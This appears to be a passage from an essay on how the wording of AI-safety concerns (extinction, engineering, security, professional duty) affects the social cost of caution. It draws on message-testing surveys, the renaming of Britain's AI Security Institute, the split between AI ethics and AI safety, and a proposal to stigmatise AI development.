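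No court has decided whether any of this amounts to an agreement. Similar public statements are not normally enough, and the letter asked the government to act. But the lawsuit shows why creating common knowledge can be awkward. A worried chief executive who says publicly that she would slow down if others did gives her rivals the information they need to cooperate, and a suspicious customer may think she is proposing a deal.

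Customers are therefore unlikely to be the reason the leaders spoke, since some customers sued. Staff are a more likely reason because so many had signed the letter, though commercial interest and sincere alarm are as hard to rule out here as they were for the letter.

The threat of an antitrust lawsuit could also keep companies quiet, even if they believed in the risks and were not embarrassed to discuss them. But a company that never wanted to slow down could exaggerate that threat and use it as an excuse. Dario Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety without breaking antitrust law. Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue, and most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but wanted regulators to explain what companies may already do.

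## Framings that might change the incentives

When OpenAI delayed its Astra model in August 2026, it gave hacking as the reason. It could have described the same delay as a precaution against human extinction, ordinary quality control, or its engineers' duty to the public. The testing would have been the same, but colleagues, investors and governments might have reacted differently. People who want more caution in AI therefore argue a lot about wording. They hope to describe safety work in a way that others can support without much damage to their reputations.

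### Five ways to describe one delay

Each of the common framings makes caution easier for some people and harder for others. The entries in this table are judgments, not measurements.

| Framing | Whose social cost it lowers | Whom it puts off | What it leaves unsaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing extinction | People who fear the worst and want company in saying so | Researchers who think it is science fiction, and many who study present harms | Which measures would help |
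| Ordinary engineering quality | Researchers whose colleagues laugh at talk of extinction | People who think the problem is political or too urgent for normal methods | That good engineering might not be enough |
| Security | Officials, and company staff who already deal with hackers | Researchers who distrust the military, and those who study bias | Harm that involves no enemy |
| Professional duty | Junior staff who have to contradict a manager | Sceptics, who may hear an accusation of negligence | Which risks are serious enough to trigger the duty |
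| Keeping the option to slow down | Company staff who don't want to slow down yet | People who want to stop now, and people who want no brake at all | When anyone would use the option |

The engineering framing has the longest record among researchers, who used it from 2016 to publish safety work without mentioning extinction. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes what this framing excludes if taken literally. Safety engineers identify hazards, estimate how likely they are and try to reduce them. That leaves out a philosopher who asks whether almost any capable machine would seek power, and someone who proposes licences for models that need a lot of computing power to train. Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer to count any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Under their definition, a researcher could say she works on AI safety without revealing whether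 she worries about extinction or biased hiring software. That would protect her, but her colleagues would learn less about her concerns.

Professional duty gives people a reason to object that doesn't depend on their own courage. A structural engineer who refuses to approve a bridge can say that her licence requires it, so her manager has less reason to think her timid or disloyal. Machine learning researchers don't need a licence. The Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society, asks its members to report signs of risk and to take "extraordinary care" with machine learning systems, but a company can hire people who have never read its code of ethics. A duty to report danger also can't settle whether there is any, because a sceptic and a worried colleague may both be conscientious and still disagree.

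The option to slow down accommodates a wider range of views than the other four framings, which helped the 2026 letter on pacing attract people who disagreed about actually slowing down.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Many researchers who study bias or misinformation dislike the extinction framing because they think it draws attention away from harms AI already causes. If they are right, making concern about extinction more respectable could make concern about present harms less respectable. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans.

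Participants in three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI causing a catastrophe, another about immediate harms such as bias, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the New York Times so that they differed in content more than in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third experiments they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how large their impact would be.

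| Effect of reading about existential risk | Earlier experiment | Final experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42, just short of significant | +0.11, not significant |

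Only the −0.42 result supports the claim that talk of existential risk distracts people from immediate harms, and it disappeared in the final and largest experiment. People remained more convinced that AI could and would cause immediate harms than existential ones, regardless of which headlines they had read.

Even if a person can worry about two things at once, a funder with a fixed budget can't spend the same money on both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about the experiments, which don't show what happens to funding or regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) doubts the charge even for institutions. Critics say that talk of existential risk brought hype and investment to AI, but the paper argues that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, which then gave people more reason to worry.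 That order of events seems right, but it doesn't show what funders would have paid for if nobody had mentioned extinction.

### Messages that move the public

Even if talk of extinction doesn't distract people, it may not move them to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans on which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. The survey tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four of the messages and picked the most and least compelling.

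Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Inequality, mental health and existential risk were the weakest themes, and existential risk came last. It ranked last or second-last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method only ranks messages against one another, so something had to come last, and it can't show whether the extinction messages would have led to more petitions than no message. Three messages per theme is also a small sample. One odd message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, and a poorly chosen message could have done the same for existential risk. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate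 to a danger nobody has experienced, but they acknowledge that they inferred these explanations from research on other subjects.

A British trial came closer to measuring action. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder, reports the results. Environmental harms scored 100 on an index of willingness to act, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that scores are relative to the highest one, so 14 probably doesn't mean that 14% of readers would act. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but that figure combines all the groups.

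Jobs ranked first in the American test but well behind the environment in Britain, perhaps because the American test did not include the environment. The focus groups may also help explain the difference. People cared deeply about jobs but often thought retraining was their own responsibility, so they rarely connected the worry to politics.

The essay's other evidence is weaker. The essay compares about 300 people at a London protest over extinction with 1,800 signatures against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, but signing a petition is much easier than joining a march. It also cites a Seismic Foundation survey in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. However, Trippenbach, who works at Seismic, and colleagues describe that concern as steady at around 60%, citing the foundation's 2025 survey among others.

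Other results are more favorable to the extinction framing. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, Americans rated extinction among the top reasons not to build advanced AI. The institute campaigns on the subject, but its result is compatible with the message tests, because people can think something is a strong reason and still not act on it. Attending a public event at Harvard about a book predicting extinction may also have made people more worried. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the median attendee's estimate of the risk was between 40% and 60% beforehand and 70% afterwards. Only 89 people answered both times, and there was no comparison group.

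News events may matter more than any phrase. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups of liberal and conservative Americans, who recorded their reactions to a script as they heard it. In July the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. In August the researchers replaced these warnings with an account of the Hugging Face attack, which most participants hadn't heard of, and catastrophic risk began to seem plausible to both groups. The report gives no figures, and the researchers made other changes to the script, including an open admission that the subject sounds like science fiction. Participants responded by mentioning films such as *2001* and *The Terminator*, apparently as a familiar way to understand the subject, although these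 films had for years made AI researchers embarrassed to discuss it.

### From the public to researchers

All of these studies measured members of the public, who risk little by saying in a survey that they are worried. A machine learning researcher might find the message about children persuasive and still not put it in a grant application. A technical phrase such as "robustness to unusual inputs" would persuade few voters, but she can use it at any conference without embarrassment. Field did test messages on AI experts, but measured only their opinions, not their actions.

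To learn how framing affects behaviour, someone could invite researchers to the same free training course in differently worded emails. One version, for example, would describe the course as a way to prevent extinction, and another as better engineering. For half the recipients, the organisers would publish the names of everyone who enrolled. If publishing names reduced enrolment much more for the extinction version than for the others, social cost would be the likely reason. If the extinction version did equally badly when enrolment was private, researchers probably found it unconvincing.

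### A change of name in London

In February 2025 Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government had set up the institute in 2023 to study and test the most capable models. It now listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among its concerns, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

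"Safety" had become an awkward word in diplomacy. Three days earlier, at a summit in Paris, the American vice-president, JD Vance, had said that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety", and Britain and the United States had declined to sign the summit's declaration. In June the American government also removed the word from its institute's name. A British official who wanted to test models for dangerous abilities could now describe the work as national security, which few ministers in either country would mock.

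The examples in the announcement all involved people misusing AI, but the institute kept studying how AI systems might escape human control, and that July it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. For this subject, the change was close to the reverse of decoupling, because the public label changed while much of the work continued. The announcement clearly demoted bias, however. The government changed its priorities and the name together, so the effect of the name alone can't be isolated. Comparing staff and spending by subject before and after February 2025 would be more informative than either label.

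Voters seem less attached to the word "security" than politicians are. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely US voters.

| Proposal | All voters | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety testing before release | 71% | 72% | 72% |
| Federal national-security testing of the most capable models | 59% | 56% | 65% |

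The security wording appealed more to Republicans than to Democrats, but Republicans still preferred the safety wording. The proposals differed in other ways too, so the label may not explain the whole gap. Experts give more support to security as a subject. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, each expert picked three top concerns from a list of 24. Weapons and cyberattacks was the most common choice, though only 26.8% picked it.

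### Which risks count as serious

When the British government left bias out of the institute's work, it took one side in an older dispute between people who work on "AI safety" and people who work on "AI ethics". In the usual stereotype, safety researchers worry about future machines that nobody can control, while ethics researchers worry about discrimination, surveillance and mistreated workers. Each group wants others to accept its risks as the serious ones. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and answers, took the opposite side from the government. It dismissed "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk and called for "serious discussion about actual risks".

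*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes the quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety researchers. Ethics researchers accuse the safety camp of speculation and elitism, and of taking money and attention from people whom AI already harms. Safety researchers accuse the ethics camp of dismissing the risk of catastrophe with insults instead of arguments. Both camps say they have suffered professionally for speaking up. Yet both distrust technology companies and support many of the same rules. Part of the quarrel is a sincere and wide disagreement about how likely AI is to escape control. But because of the insults, a researcher who studies biased hiring software and also fears that AI will cause human extinction could lose standing with both groups.

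Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared published research in AI ethics and AI safety. They collected 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, mostly from laboratories and research groups, and sorted them by the risks mentioned in their titles and abstracts. Ethics papers were mostly about discrimination and exclusion. Safety papers were most often about badly specified systems, such as a model that fits its training data too closely or a benchmark that measures the wrong thing. Much published AI safety research is therefore ordinary engineering, and critics who think the field is all about extinction overlook most of it.

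The two fields also share several concerns, including systems nobody can interpret, unreliable benchmarks, secrecy about training data and weak governance. Their papers have grown more similar over time, mainly because safety papers have become more like ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that some of the similarity may come from authors using the same AI tools to polish their prose.

The study probably overstates how close safety and ethics researchers are. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left out blog posts, where safety researchers talk about extinction more freely than in papers. One person did the final sorting. Researchers can also write similar abstracts and still refuse to sit on a panel together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want the fields to work on their shared problems while arguing openly about the rest. They distinguish this from politely attending the same conference and never discussing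 what divides them. Such politeness makes it socially easier to attend, but it doesn't make it easier to hold a mixed view.

### Making AI development shameful

The aim so far has been to reduce the social penalty for caution. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, has described the opposite approach, which is to make AI development itself disreputable. In a May 2023 essay, he predicted a moral backlash that could slow AI more than any regulation. He took no position there on whether this would be good, but said he would probably end up arguing for it as a strategy.

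Miller starts from the observation that people treat harmful things as evil in order to limit them. He expected unemployment, sexual uses of AI and AI-assisted violence to cause outrage, with decades of science fiction having prepared the audience. The stigma would then spread by contact:

- Researchers would leave. They are used to high status, have little practice at being hated and can find well-paid work elsewhere.
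- Investors would avoid AI companies, as some already avoid tobacco and weapons.
- Suppliers of chips, cloud computing, banking and legal advice would not want the association.
- Governments would find bans easier to pass, as they did with chemical weapons after the First World War and with human cloning.

The argument appeals to people who have given up on voluntary restraint. A stigma needs no treaty, and because it would affect money as well as reputation, it could influence companies that care only about profit. It would also influence people who sincerely think AI is safe, since they too would have to explain their jobs to their families. But the evidence consists of analogies, and readers of the essay challenged them. One pointed out that the internet and video games had survived plenty of disgust. Cloning offered uncertain profits from specialised work, whereas AI runs on the same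 computers as everything else and makes money at every step. Miller replied that AI's largest promised benefits are speculative, and that the public would stop believing in them once it saw AI as evil.

Miller's own account of stigmatised fields suggests another problem. He says that researchers who stay in them tend to be disagreeable and thick-skinned. Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers, and a backlash drives out the 50 who care what others think. The laboratory now works more slowly, but it has also lost many of the people most likely to object to a reckless release, and it will replace them with people who don't mind the disapproval. If the work moves to a company or country where nobody disapproves, it may not slow down at all.

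Miller rejects violence, which he thinks would discredit the cause. Yet in the future he describes, parents disown children who work in AI, landlords refuse to house them, and police may be too disgusted to protect them. Anyone who created that much hatred would find it hard to be confident that nobody would act on it violently. The stigma would also fall on safety researchers at AI companies, because in Miller's account anyone near the work becomes tainted.

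The other danger is polarisation. Miller compares the possible stigma to that of being a white nationalist or a transphobe, and American conservatives and liberals disagree about whom those labels fit. For now, the parties differ very little on AI. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an experiment in seven countries, found that political ideology did not affect support for regulating AI. A moral campaign could end this agreement if one party adopted it as its own. Outrage might also target the wrong systems. One reader of Miller's essay expected the backlash to come from misuse of narrow AI. A government could respond to that by banning sexual chatbots while companies kept training more powerful models.

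A narrower stigma would avoid some of these problems. The researchers who condemned Yannic Kilcher's bot in 2022 objected to a particular release, not to language modelling itself. People could attach similar shame to releasing an untested model or hiding an accident. An engineer can escape that disapproval by behaving better, which she can't do if her whole profession is in disgrace. But outsiders would need honest audits to know which companies had skipped the tests.

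### Making safety work admirable

Supporters of safety research have mostly preferred rewards, such as prizes and fellowships, over shaming. Their field still lacks some ordinary sources of prestige. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found two established conferences for AI ethics but no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to AI safety. A doctoral student in safety may therefore have no specialist venue whose name would impress a hiring committee. A respected conference and more professorships would help. Companies could also promote staff who find dangerous flaws as readily as those who ship products.

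Raising the prestige of safety work makes few enemies, but unlike stigma, it puts no pressure on people who do other work. If the number of safety researchers in a laboratory of 100 rises from 10 to 30, the other 70 can carry on as before. Some of the 30 may also be doing much the same commercial work, relabelled as safety. Prestige tends to go to clever papers, and an employee who delays a release by finding a fault may have nothing to publish. An award for stopping a bad release would be a better test of what a company admires than an award for the best safety paper.

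The two strategies conflict if the stigma covers all AI work, because few people would want a prestigious job in an industry that their friends despise. The strategies fit together better if people admire an engineer for reporting a fault and look down on a manager for ignoring it.

### Does soft wording hide the claim that matters?

Critics such as Nate Soares complain that people who use mild language win support by concealing what they really fear. A fair test is whether supporters would withdraw their support once they learned of that fear. The AI Policy Institute's survey suggests that most American voters would not. In the survey, 86% agreed that there should be a guaranteed off switch, and 84% agreed that losing control of AI is a serious risk that Congress should address. Both questions encouraged agreement and mentioned no costs, so the percentages are probably too high, but agreement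 was almost the same when the question mentioned the danger.

Support depended heavily on how much was being asked for. When the choice was between mandatory standards and a temporary ban on more powerful systems, 66% chose the standards and 21% the ban. The standards option mentioned bioweapons and AI evading human control. So campaigners may lose more voters by asking for a ban than by saying what they are afraid of, and they can describe the danger frankly while making a modest request.

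Support that doesn't depend on the frightening claim about losing control of AI has a limit, though. In the first round of focus groups, Engagious found that people backed all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. They weren't misled about those policies, which make sense for several reasons. But the same people might not support halting a popular and profitable model that had harmed no one, because only the claim about losing control would justify that. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger over chatbots and teenage suicide will lead to general rules on testing, audits and liability, which could later cover catastrophic risks too. They accept that it might lead only to age limits.

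The charge is harder to dismiss among researchers. A worried scientist who says "robustness" when she means "extinction" protects her reputation, but she adds to pluralistic ignorance, in which colleagues who privately share her worry assume that few others do. Saying "extinction" therefore remains as damaging to a researcher's reputation as before. She could keep the safer wording for her paper's title and tell colleagues in a sentence why she chose the subject.

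Organisers of a mildly worded letter could tell a random half of the people they approach that its drafters fear extinction, and tell the other half nothing. If fewer people in the first half signed, the difference would give a rough estimate of how many signatures depended on leaving that out.
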